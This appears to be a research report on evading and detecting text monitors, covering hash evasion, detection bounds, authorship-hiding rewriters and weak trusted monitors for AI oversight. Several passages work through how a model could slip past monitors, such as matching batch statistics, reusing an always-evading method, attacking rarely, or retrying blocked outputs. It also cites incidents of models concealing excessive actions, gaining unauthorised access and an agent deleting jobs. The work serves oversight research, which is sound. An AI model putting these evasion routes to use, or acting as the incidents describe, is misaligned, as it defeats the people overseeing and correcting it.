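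Researchers have measured how well fixed thresholds withstand deliberate evasion more fully for images. Perceptual hashing turns an image into a short code, and similar-looking images get similar codes. A match monitor compares the code with those of known illegal images and flags the image if the distance between codes is below a threshold. Companies and governments have proposed running such checks on people's phones before a messaging app encrypts their pictures.

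Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five hashing methods against an attacker who could see the hash of any image but didn't know how the method worked. The attacker made small changes to an image until its hash differed from the original's by more than the threshold. The attack succeeded for more than 99.9% of images, even at the widest of three thresholds. Wider thresholds required larger changes, but most were still hard to see.

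The table shows the estimated number of innocent images that PDQ, Facebook's hashing method, would flag each day on WhatsApp, where people shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. PDQ's codes have 256 bits, and the distance is the number of bits that differ between two codes. The record contained 100,000 images.

| Distance threshold | Innocent images flagged per day |
|---|---|
| 70 | About 1 million |
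| 85 | About 130 million |
| 90 | About 1.6 billion |

An altered image that no longer matches its original may still match another image in the database. With 500,000 images in the database and the widest threshold, this happened so often that only 23% of the altered images evaded PDQ. But Jain and colleagues found that PDQ flagged innocent images about as often at these settings, so it was catching the altered ones by chance. Adding altered copies to the database would not help much, because 50 altered versions of the same image differed from each other by about the threshold distance.

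Evading a text monitor is harder than evading an image monitor for two reasons. Someone can change every pixel slightly without visible effect, but every changed word is visible and may alter the meaning. The attacker in the image study could also see the codes, while the operator of a text monitor can keep its scores private. Neither difference reduces false alarms, which depend only on how close innocent texts come to the texts on record.

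## Detecting one rewritten text and detecting many: proofs and tests

Each experiment so far tested particular monitors, and a rewriter that defeats one monitor may fail against a better one. Two proofs from 2023 apply to the best possible monitor. The first establishes a limit on how well any detector can judge a single text, and the second shows how fast that limit rises when the detector can judge many texts from the same source together.

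### The distance between two sources

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources differ in how likely they are to produce particular texts. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probabilities that each source's next text belongs to the set. TV is 0 if both sources produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text can come from both.

Suppose that reports by a model and by people differ only in how they open:

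| Opening | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 40% | 30% |
| Definition | 30% | 20% |
| Question | 20% | 25% |
| Anecdote | 10% | 25% |

The set that best separates the model's reports from people's contains those that open with a summary or a definition. It covers 70% of the model's reports and 50% of people's, so the total variation distance is 0.2.

A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a set, namely the texts it flags. Its detection rate is the probability that a text by the model belongs to that set, and its false positive rate is the same probability for a text by a person. The difference between the two can't exceed TV, which gives

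detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If TV is 0.2 and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of the model's texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues turned this into a limit on AUROC, which equals the area under a graph of the detection rate against the false positive rate. The inequality keeps the graph below a line that starts at a height of TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The area above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

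AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.68.

Even the best detector may fall well short of these limits. In the example, the strongest sign that the model wrote a report is that it opens with a definition. A detector that flagged one in twenty of the reports that open this way would have a false positive rate of 1% but catch only 1.5% of the model's reports. The best possible AUROC is about 0.62. Sadasivan and colleagues show that some pairs of sources reach the limit exactly, but most pairs need not reach it.

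### What the limit does and doesn't rule out

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that as models get better at imitating people, TV will shrink and detection will become unreliable. Nobody can measure TV directly for real writing, because there are too many possible texts. They therefore divided the vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group's label, and compared how often short sequences of labels appeared in web pages and in GPT-2's text. The distance was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2. But replacing words with labels discards most of the differences between texts, so apart from sampling error, the method can only underestimate TV.

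The formula also gives a minimum TV from any detector's AUROC. In the Reddit tests by Rivera Soto and colleagues, a style detector scored 0.99 on comments that GPT-4o mini had paraphrased, which implies a TV above 0.8. Fast-DetectGPT scored only 0.59 on the same comments. A low score from one detector is therefore poor evidence that two sources have become hard to tell apart.

The proof holds for any two sources, including two language models. If a strong model learned to imitate a small trusted model perfectly, TV would be 0 and no style monitor could tell their texts apart. For a monitor that checks for particular content, such as a dangerous set of instructions, the two sources are texts that convey the instructions and texts that don't. A rewrite that keeps the content always belongs to the first group, so TV is 1 however much the wording changes, and the proof puts no limit on a monitor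 that judges content correctly. When a cosine monitor misses a faithful rewrite, the cause is a weakness in the encoder or the threshold.

A difference can also exist but be too hard to compute. Language models choose their words using pseudorandom numbers, calculated from a short starting value called a seed. Since there are far fewer seeds than possible texts, a model can produce only a tiny fraction of them. Critics of the proof pointed out that this makes the TV between the model and people almost 1, so the proof would place no meaningful limit on detection. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no detector could exploit this in a reasonable time without knowing the seed, and they prove that the limit still holds for such detectors, with a negligible correction. Related impossibility results concern filters with less computing power than the model they check, which can miss differences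 that a stronger filter would find.

The limit doesn't cover a search of stored outputs, such as the retrieval defence of Krishna and colleagues. The limit assumes that the detector's rule is fixed before the source produces the text, whereas a record search compares the text with what the source produced. Suppose two people each write down random 20-digit numbers. TV is 0, so nobody could tell from a number alone who wrote it, but someone with a copy of the first person's list almost always could. For a paraphrased text, the record helps as long as the rewrite resembles the stored original.

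### Why many texts are easier to judge than one

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to examine. For example, someone checking whether a program runs a social media account can read all of the account's posts.

Their proof relies on counting. In 100 reports, the model will open with a summary or a definition about 70 times, and people will do so about 50 times. A detector can count these openings and flag any batch with more than 60. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance that either count falls on the wrong side of the halfway point. For *n* independent texts, that chance is at most exp(−n × TV²/2), which is 13.5% here. If TV_n is the distance between whole batches of *n* texts, it follows that

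TV_n ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−n × TV²/2)

The table shows the minimum distance between batches for two starting values of TV. Where the formula gives a value below the single-text distance, the table shows the single-text distance instead, because adding texts never makes two sources harder to separate.

| Texts in the batch | TV = 0.2 for one text | TV = 0.1 for one text |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
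| 100 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 400 | Over 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 800 | Over 0.99 | 0.96 |

If a rewriter halves TV, the detector needs four times as many texts. In their survey, Ghosal and colleagues say the number needed grows exponentially with the overlap between the sources, but the formula gives this slower growth.

The minimum is also conservative. In the example, a detector that flags any batch with at least 63 such openings would catch about 95% of the model's batches and wrongly flag 0.6% of people's batches. The best detector for single reports caught 1.5% of the model's reports at a similar false positive rate.

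The proof describes the best detector, which knows exactly how the two sources differ. A more practical method is to run an ordinary detector on each text and average the scores. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with the same spread for both sources, a detector with an AUROC of 0.55 on single texts would reach about 0.69 by averaging 16 texts and 0.90 by averaging 100. But averaging doesn't help if the two sources have the same average score. Training a rewriter against a detector can make the averages match, which may be why the rewriter built by Rivera Soto and colleagues went undetected when they averaged over 50 Reddit comments.

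Chakraborty and colleagues tested their argument on news stories and encyclopedia passages that GPT-2 had continued from the first 50 tokens. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 with one text and 0.97 with two. This gain is suspiciously large, because on the bell-curve assumption a second independent text should have raised the AUROC to only about 0.81. One possible explanation is that some texts appeared in both training and test pairs.

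In tests, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as texts got longer. Paraphrasing lowered one detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still improved with length. A longer text isn't the same as several independent ones, though, because its sentences share a subject and often a plan.

### When the texts are related or mixed

Sadasivan and colleagues objected that independent texts may be hard to get. Sentences in a document are related, a teacher can't ask a student for dozens of essays, and a person may edit some of a bot's posts. The last objection matters because the formula assumes that every text in the batch comes from the same source.

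Suppose one text in ten comes from the model in the example and people wrote the rest. The distance between this mixture and ordinary human writing is 0.02 per text instead of 0.2. To guarantee a distance of 0.96 between batches, the detector would need 20,000 texts instead of 200, and 2,000 of them would be the model's. Pooling therefore works much better against a source that disguises all of its texts than against one that disguises only some of them.

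Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a version for related texts. They divide the texts into groups, such as texts on the same topic, and describe the dependence within a group by a number ρ, which is 0 if the texts are independent and 1 if the expected result for each text is the average of the earlier ones. The detector needs more texts when the groups are larger or ρ is higher. They conclude that detection is still possible for any TV above 0, but their proof doesn't support this when the dependence is strong. For a single long series of related texts with a TV of 0.2, the guarantee disappears once ρ exceeds 0.1, however many texts the detector collects.

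A rewriter can also plan a whole batch at once. In the example, the model could keep count of its openings so that exactly half of every 100 reports begin with a summary or a definition, which is the average for people. A detector that flags batches with more than 60 such openings would then never flag the model.

### Pooling Reddit comments

Bao and Carpuat (2024), in *Keep It Private*, measured how much pooling comments helps to identify their writer. They took 16 Reddit comments from each of 100 people and searched for those people among 68,000 candidates, each represented by 16 other comments. The search used LUAR, a style encoder of the kind that Rivera Soto and colleagues used. The right person was among the top eight candidates 2% of the time when the search used one comment per person, and 93% of the time when it used all 16.

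Guessing would put the right person in the top eight about 0.01% of the time, so even one comment contained some information. The rise from 2% to 93% is much faster than the formula guarantees for a TV of 0.2, because at that TV it guarantees nothing for 16 texts. The formula gives only a minimum, though, and two people's styles can have a TV far above 0.2.

Bao and Carpuat then tested KiP, a rewriter they had trained with rewards for moving a text away from its original in LUAR's embedding space while keeping the meaning, grammar and fluency. With one version of KiP, the search placed the right person in the top eight 0% of the time when given one rewritten comment and 4% of the time when given 16.

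This result overstates KiP's effectiveness, because KiP had been trained to mislead LUAR, the same encoder used to identify the authors. LUAR is also easily misled by simple changes. Its success rate fell from 93% to 30% when Bao and Carpuat only put the comments in lower case and removed line breaks, repeated spaces and repeated punctuation. An operator could reverse most of that drop by cleaning up both sets of comments in the same way before comparing them.

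A second identifier, which compares short sequences of characters and was not used to train KiP, gave a different result. It had to decide whether a rewritten set of comments and an unaltered set had the same author. KiP misled it with sets of two and four comments, but by eight comments the rewriting no longer made a difference. Bao and Carpuat tested only pairs by the same author, so the test doesn't show how often this identifier would have wrongly linked two different people.

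The rewrites didn't always keep the meaning. The average cosine similarity between original and rewrite was 0.77 for this version of KiP. In one example, the original comment called a quarter of someone's statements half true, and the rewrite called them false.

### Choosing the rewrites together

KiP rewrites each comment without regard to the others. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, built a system called AAST that chooses a person's rewrites as a set. It works in four steps:

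1. A summarising model reduces each text to a shorter and less specific version.
2. A language model, either Mistral-Small or Phi-4, writes four new texts from that version.
3. The system discards the two that most resemble the original.
4. It chooses between the remaining two by how each would affect the whole set.

For the last step, Ma and colleagues split each person's texts into two bundles, as if an investigator were trying to match them. Every draft gets the score

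0.6 × (similarity to the same person's other bundle) − 0.4 × (average similarity to the eight closest bundles by other people)

The system selects the draft with the lowest score, which makes the person's two bundles less alike and moves each one closer to other people's. If two drafts score almost the same, it selects the one that shares fewer character sequences with the person's other bundle.

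The main tests used 250 people's Reddit posts about financial hardship and 250 people's blog entries. The same rewriter processed both bundles, and LUAR was used to match them. The table gives the Reddit results as percentages. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the right person's position in the ranking, so it is 100% if the right person always comes first and 50% if they always come second. The meaning score comes from an entailment model. RUPTA is a rewriter designed to remove private details, and JAMDEC is the earlier system that restricts a small model's choice of words.

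| Rewriter | Top eight, 1 text | Top eight, 8 texts | Top eight, 16 texts | Mean reciprocal rank, 16 texts | Meaning score, 16 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | |
| RUPTA with Mistral-Small | 40.6 | 99.2 | 100 | 98.0 | 86.1 |
| KiP | 17.6 | 86.4 | 97.8 | 92.7 | 72.8 |
| JAMDEC | 8.4 | 41.6 | 74.8 | 54.7 | 45.8 |
| AAST with Phi-4, each text chosen alone | 14.5 | 53.3 | 75.1 | 52.6 | 72.0 |
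| AAST with Phi-4, texts chosen together | 3.6 | 31.8 | 60.7 | 39.8 | 72.9 |

Guessing would put the right person in the top eight 3.2% of the time, and AAST reduced LUAR almost to that rate when it had one text from each bundle. With 16 texts, LUAR found 60.7% of people, up from 54.2% with 14, so larger bundles would probably have exposed more. Someone who had tested AAST only on single texts would have concluded that it hid people completely.

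KiP did much worse here than in Bao and Carpuat's test. Ma and colleagues used far fewer candidates, which makes the search easier, but they also matched rewritten texts with each other, whereas Bao and Carpuat matched rewritten comments with unaltered ones. If a rewriter changes all of a person's texts in the same way, they can stop resembling the originals but still resemble one another. A style monitor may therefore recognise a disguised model more easily from its other disguised outputs than from samples of its normal writing.

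Rewriting each text separately lowered the mean reciprocal rank at 16 texts from 99.8% to 52.6%. Joint selection lowered it further, to 39.8%, with almost no change in the meaning score. Joint selection therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the total reduction, though Ma and colleagues call it the main source of AAST's advantage. On blogs, joint selection lowered the top-eight rate at 16 texts from 73.2% to 61.4%.

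AAST also had an advantage because it used LUAR to choose its drafts. Ma and colleagues therefore added tests with identifiers that count sequences of characters and words. One of these identifiers put the right Reddit user in the top eight 22.4% of the time after AAST with Phi-4, compared with 39.8% after JAMDEC, 64.3% after KiP and 79.2% without rewriting. The identifier, which they describe as independent, is only partly so because AAST settles close choices by comparing character sequences of similar lengths.

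Another test measured how well a verifier from the PAN contests could identify whether two bundles of Reddit posts were by the same person. On unaltered posts, its AUROC was 0.52 for single posts, which is close to guessing, and 0.90 for bundles of 16. After AAST with Mistral-Small rewrote the posts, the AUROC was 0.49 for single posts and 0.64 for bundles. Bundling helped much less after rewriting, but it still raised the AUROC above chance.

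Matching across different kinds of writing was harder. Ma and colleagues took articles and tweets by 500 journalists, rewrote one kind and tried to match it with the other. The right journalist was in the top eight between 5.0% and 14.7% of the time, depending on the rewriter and the identifier. An operator who wants to pool a model's outputs may therefore learn much less by comparing its emails with its reports than by comparing its emails with each other.

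The meaning scores are hard to interpret because they rise with the number of texts in a bundle for every rewriter. For AAST with Phi-4, they rise from 55.1 to 72.9. They rise just as much when AAST chooses each text separately, in which case larger bundles shouldn't make the rewrites more faithful. A score of 72.9 therefore doesn't mean that 73% of the meaning survived. AAST's texts also averaged 107 words, compared with 159 for the originals, so some detail must have been lost. No human raters checked the results, though Ma and colleagues read some examples and found that AAST kept the central events, while JAMDEC often lost them.

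### Linking authors by content

A rewrite that removes every trace of style can still reveal its author through the facts it keeps. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lermen and colleagues, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, in which language models linked pseudonymous profiles by extracting and matching signals from users' histories. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that AAST leaves some private topics, events and preferences in the text because it tries to preserve meaning.

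Pooling posts makes such details much more revealing. Suppose one post mentions a town where one person in 1,000 lives, another mentions a job that one in 500 has, and a third mentions an illness that affects one in 200. Each detail fits many people, but if the three are unrelated, only one person in 100 million fits all three. A style rewriter that keeps the meaning has to keep these details too.

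AAST has an optional step that replaces usernames, web links, numbers, emojis and similar markers with placeholders. Ma and colleagues left it out of the main Reddit tests because it can remove useful content. With this step, the top-eight rate for 16 Reddit posts rewritten with Mistral-Small fell from 63.7% to 13.5%, but the meaning score also fell, from 72.6 to 50.6.

When AAST kept all four drafts of each text instead of discarding two, the top-eight rate fell to 6.3% without a further loss in the meaning score, which was 50.8. A stronger model could write many more than four drafts, so these results probably understate what joint selection can achieve when the rewriter has a copy of the encoder.

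## What this implies for oversight by a weaker trusted monitor

Most of the rewriters in these experiments were small models or simple programs, and they rewrote texts that someone else had written. In AI oversight, the rewriter could be the most capable model a company has, and the monitor would be a weaker model that the company has more reason to trust.

### Weaker monitors in practice

In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model much more capable than its predecessors at research and engineering. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, monitors most of the work that Mythos Preview does as an agent inside the company. One version of the monitor reads only what Mythos Preview wrote, including its reasoning, and another also reads the instructions it received. These versions flag between 0.3% and 1.2% of ordinary traffic. A second stage discards most of the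 flags, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. The monitoring and review happen after the model has acted, so they can detect harm but not prevent it.

OpenAI has a similar system for its own coding agents. Its GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews each session after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026).

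A strong monitor notices more, but it may share the flaws of the model it checks or cooperate with it. Anthropic tested for cooperation by giving Claude models chances to overlook misconduct by another copy of themselves. It found nothing concerning, though it describes the tests as small and probably not very realistic. A weak monitor is less likely to cooperate but misses more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a small test in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) in which monitors missed more often as the agent's capability lead over them grew.

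Weaker trusted monitors are language models that read and interpret a text, while a similarity monitor only compares two embeddings. The evidence on rewriting therefore applies directly to a company that uses a similarity score as one of its checks, but only by analogy to a monitor like Opus 4.6. The analogy has some support, since paraphrasing also changed the verdicts of the guard models that Pinneri and Louizos tested.

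A similarity monitor also usually has less information, because it sees only the finished text. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors shown only an agent's actions and final answers did much worse than monitors shown only its reasoning.

### What the experiments measured and what is inferred

The experiments measured whether a rewriter can move a text past a fixed threshold while keeping its content. The best evidence that it can comes from code, where disguised homework programs behaved exactly like the originals. The evidence for prose is weaker, because studies either measured meaning with another similarity score or found errors in many successful rewrites.

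The claim that a frontier model would make fewer errors is an inference with some experimental support. ForgePrint's larger teacher model stayed faithful about twice as often as its small student, but none of the rewriting experiments tested a frontier model against a monitor that its operator relied on.

Concluding that a model would disguise its outputs without being asked requires a further inference, because researchers instructed or trained the rewriter to do so in nearly all the experiments. The closest thing to an exception is the MemFree filter, which models evaded without being told to, but only because it kept making them choose another word.

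Anthropic reports, as a rough figure, that its monitoring caught Mythos Preview being dishonest about excessive actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. For a system that produces 10,000 outputs a day, that is at most one case every 50 days. The figure includes only what the monitoring caught, so it doesn't measure how often the model hid something successfully. A model's own inclinations also matter much less if a person asks it to disguise a text.

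### How oversight differs from the experiments

Many of the rewriters could see the monitor's scores, so their success rates overstate how often a model without that access would succeed. The program that imitated other programmers' styles succeeded 77% of the time with the scores and 52% without them. A company that keeps its scores private may still give away information about them in training. Bengio and colleagues warn that a monitor can become unreliable if developers use its scores to optimise the system it watches. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a precaution against this. When the company added a new monitor to its riskier training environments, it modified the monitor so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

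Secrecy is also fragile. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring depends to a significant extent on the model not knowing where the monitoring is weak. When researchers asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses, it did not name the ones the company already knew about. This gives some reassurance about that model, but not about its successors.

A monitored model may get only one attempt at evasion, because a flagged output can lead to an investigation. This limit makes evasion harder than in experiments with unlimited drafts, or for a student who can discard a badly scoring draft without anyone knowing. But if the system simply asks for a new version whenever it blocks an output, the model has as many attempts as the student.

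Some experiments counted any rewrite that evaded the monitor as a success. But a harmful program also has to run, and harmful instructions have to be correct, so the rate of useful successes is lower. On news summaries, ForgePrint's student reached its target style in 69% of its rewrites, but only 26% reached the style and also stayed faithful. This gap should be smaller for a stronger model, which would make fewer mistakes.

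A similarity-based monitor needs a reference text to compare outputs with. In most experiments on match monitors, the original was on record, so their detection rates overstate how well these monitors would catch new kinds of harm, which may resemble nothing the operator has stored. A drift monitor always has an approved text to compare with, but the one Frias audited still missed every changed instruction. For a style monitor, a company can collect unlimited samples of its own model's writing, which is more than most experiments had.

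Most of the experiments judged one text at a time, but a company can examine everything a model has written. Pooling the outputs in this way makes evasion harder for a model that misbehaves often, but makes little difference for one that misbehaves once. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent summary of the company's later report, describes attacks on customers through stolen accounts or keys. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

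These adjustments don't yield a single corrected figure. Private scores, few attempts and the need for working output all favour the operator, while stronger rewriters and missing references favour the model. A missing reference can outweigh all the other factors because it reduces a match monitor's detection rate to almost zero.

### False alarms

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a day, one of which is harmful, and the monitor has a false positive rate of 1%. The expected number of false alarms is

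9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 a day

Even if the monitor catches the harmful output, fewer than 1% of that day's alarms are real. The number of false alarms doesn't depend on the detection rate, so a monitor that catches no harmful outputs creates just as much work.

The monitor raises about 700 false alarms a week, 14 times the number of cases that Anthropic's researchers read. A second stage can reduce that to a number they can read. The one Anthropic describes discards about 95% of one monitor's flags, which would leave 35 false alarms a week, but it may also discard real cases. When Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal test to a day's traffic, the second stage kept four. At that rate, if the monitor caught 85% of real cases, the two stages together would catch 68%, although five transcripts are far too few for a reliable estimate.

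The people who review the remaining cases also make mistakes. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

A detection rate also applies only to the outputs that the monitor reads. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists sampling rates from 100% of the reasoning in common agent software to 0.02% of traffic outside the main categories. A monitor that catches 85% of the harmful outputs it reads, but reads only a quarter of all outputs, catches 21% of all harmful outputs. If it reads 0.02%, it catches fewer than one in 5,000. The summary describes an incident in which an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

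### The chance that every harmful output passes

If a monitor catches each harmful output with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that all *k* of them pass is

(1 − d)^k

The table uses three detection rates from earlier experiments. Record searches caught roughly 85% of texts that a program had paraphrased once. The second rate, 21%, is the most any detector can achieve at a 1% false positive rate when the total variation distance is 0.2. The deployed drift monitor in Frias's audit caught nothing.

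| Detection rate | 1 output | 3 outputs | 5 outputs | 10 outputs | 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15% | 0.3% | 0.008% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.21 | 79% | 49% | 31% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By this calculation, even a weak monitor is useful against a plan that needs many harmful outputs. With a detection rate of 0.21, the monitor has about an even chance of catching at least one of three harmful outputs, and a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20.

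The calculation is wrong if the outputs pass or fail together. Suppose a detection rate of 0.85 is an average over many ways of rewriting, of which 15% always evade the monitor and 85% never do. A model that picks one way at random and uses it every time has a 15% chance of getting everything through, whether it produces one harmful output or 20. For five outputs, that chance is about 2,000 times the figure in the table.

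More generally, if a share *w* of the methods always works and the monitor catches the others at a rate *c*, the chance that every output passes is

w + (1 − w)(1 − c)^k

As the number of outputs, *k*, grows, the second term approaches zero and the risk falls toward, but never below, *w*, the share of methods that always work. If the model can find out which methods these are, its chance of success approaches 100%.

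Real monitors probably fall between these extremes. The coding agents that Moumoula and colleagues tested got very different similarity scores from identical instructions, so some of the variation is between attempts. But in the author-hiding experiments by Shokri and colleagues, rewriting hid some people almost completely and barely affected others, which suggests that a rewriter that succeeds once with a given kind of text will often succeed again. In Anthropic's tests, detection rates ranged from nearly 0% to 100% depending on the kind of attack, so an average over all the tests would be a poor guide to how well a single repeated method could work.

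Repeated attempts favor the model if it needs only one success and blocked attempts have no consequences. If the monitor detects each attempt with probability *d*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts passes is 1 − d^k. With a detection rate of 0.85, this is 56% for five attempts and 80% for ten. The operator therefore has to investigate what the monitor blocks for repeated attempts to work against the model.

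Anthropic argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which would give the monitor several chances to catch it. Suppose the model attacks with probability *p* on each of *n* good opportunities. For large *n*, the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37%, which occurs when *p* is 1/*n*. So the model is more likely to attack never or at least twice than exactly once.

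But models that never attack make up more than half of that remainder. Among models that attack at least once at this rate, about 58% attack exactly once. The argument works better for models that attack more often. With an average of three attacks, only about 16% of the models that attack at all stop at one. The argument is weakest for models that attack very rarely, which are also the models that testing before release is most likely to miss.

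### Remedies and their costs

**Pooling** would do little in the example, because 9,999 of the 10,000 outputs are innocent and the harmful one hardly changes the average. It is better suited to detecting a habit, such as a strong model regularly writing texts that are supposed to come from the trusted one. Rewritten texts can keep traces of their source, and Chakraborty and colleagues proved that even small differences become detectable over enough independent texts. However, the operator has to store the texts and wait until there are enough of them, and the model may do harm in the meantime. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is moving towards storing data from its most capable models for 30 days, although it has arrangements with some customers to store nothing.

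**Normalising before comparison** worked on program code, but only against disguises it had a rule for. For prose, a trusted model would have to restate all 10,000 outputs a day in plain language, and nobody could test the restatements for new errors. The claim that restating them would remove much of the disguise is an inference from the results on code.

**Judging meaning pair by pair** means giving a trusted model both texts and asking whether they agree. Frias proposes using such a judge only for the kinds of change it has been shown to catch, and presents this as a direction that has not yet been demonstrated to work. The caution is reasonable, because an entailment model, which also reads the two texts together, did little better than guessing on the audit's second collection of texts. Nvidia's developers had better results using a language model to look for disguised test questions,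 but nobody had altered those questions to mislead that particular judge.

A judge must run at least once for each pair it reads, so operators often use a similarity score to choose the pairs. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* describes a way to set the threshold. The program tries 200 thresholds and counts the pairs that pass both the threshold and four separate checks. It then keeps the highest threshold that gives the maximum count, so the similarity score removes only pairs that the checks would have rejected. The method needs no labelled examples, but this guarantee covers only the pairs used to set the threshold. A deliberate rewriter could produce a pair that scores below it.

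Even when better judging works, it can take more computing time and flag more ordinary traffic. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when it has more computing time, especially if it can also read the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic let one of its monitors reason before answering, detection of invented dangerous transcripts rose from 92% to 100%, but the share of ordinary traffic it flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%. In the example, that increases the number of flags from 30 to 100 a day.

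**Random human review** is the only one of these remedies in which a text's wording doesn't affect whether someone checks it, but it can take a long time to find a harmful output. If one of the 10,000 outputs each day is harmful and people read 100 of them, they have a 1% chance of reading the harmful one that day and a 26% chance of reading at least one within a month. At the $2 per article that Russell and colleagues paid each reader, this would cost $200 a day, and technical material would cost more because it needs experts.

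Human review of random outputs is mainly useful for measuring what the other monitors miss. If reviewers read 3,000 random outputs and find nothing harmful, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. That limit is still ten times the rate in the example. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and behavioural tests, and found few important misses. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. But reviewers have to recognise harm, and Bengio and colleagues note that people tend to trust AI systems too much.

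**Limiting what the score is used for** is the easiest remedy. Frias recommends treating cosine similarity as a measure of how much the wording has changed, and never relying on it alone to decide whether two texts call for the same action. The monitor could still use a high score to identify a near-copy of a confidential document, and a low score to send a heavily reworded instruction to a judge. Separate programs could compare the numbers in the two texts and look for changes such as "must" to "should". Medical software has used dedicated programs to detect negation since 2001, because a patient record that says "no sign of pneumonia" looks much like one that reports it. The drawback is that many harmless texts will need a second check, because the operator can no longer treat a high score as approval.

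Frias also recommends testing any monitor on texts that its developers did not write, including pairs with nearly the same words but opposite meanings. Such testing takes little effort, and it would have revealed the deployed drift monitor's flaws before anyone relied on it.

### Two ways to read the evidence

One reading is that similarity monitors fail against a deliberate rewriter. A fixed threshold responds partly to wording, which a capable model can change. The drift monitor failed even though nobody chose the changes to evade it, and programs far weaker than current models got copied homework past Moss. On this reading, a similarity monitor may make oversight worse, because a low alarm count can reassure an operator when the model has learned to avoid alarms.

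The other reading is that most of what a monitor has to catch is not deliberately disguised. Anthropic reports that when Mythos Preview ignored instructions to get past an obstacle, it usually did so openly. A company may also want to catch employees who paste confidential text into a message, or models that recite memorised passages. A similarity score can check thousands of texts for such copying with very little computation, and evading it takes effort and risks introducing errors. This reading has limits, since open misconduct is also the easiest kind to find, and a similarity monitor will catch it only if something similar is on record.

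Both readings are compatible with using several safeguards together, which Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. Anthropic learned the value of this from three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, and that configuration was wrong.

How much a weak monitor adds depends on how the operator combines it with the others. Suppose a similarity monitor catches 21% of disguised outputs and a judge catches 85%. When both read every output and either can raise an alarm, together they catch 88% if their misses are independent, and 85% if the judge already catches everything the similarity monitor does. In either case, the similarity monitor adds at most three percentage points, along with up to 100 more false alarms a day. If the judge reads only what the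 similarity monitor flags, the two catch about 18% if their misses are independent, and never more than 21%. To save money without this loss, the operator can set a much lower threshold for sending texts to the judge and have the judge also read a random sample of texts below it.
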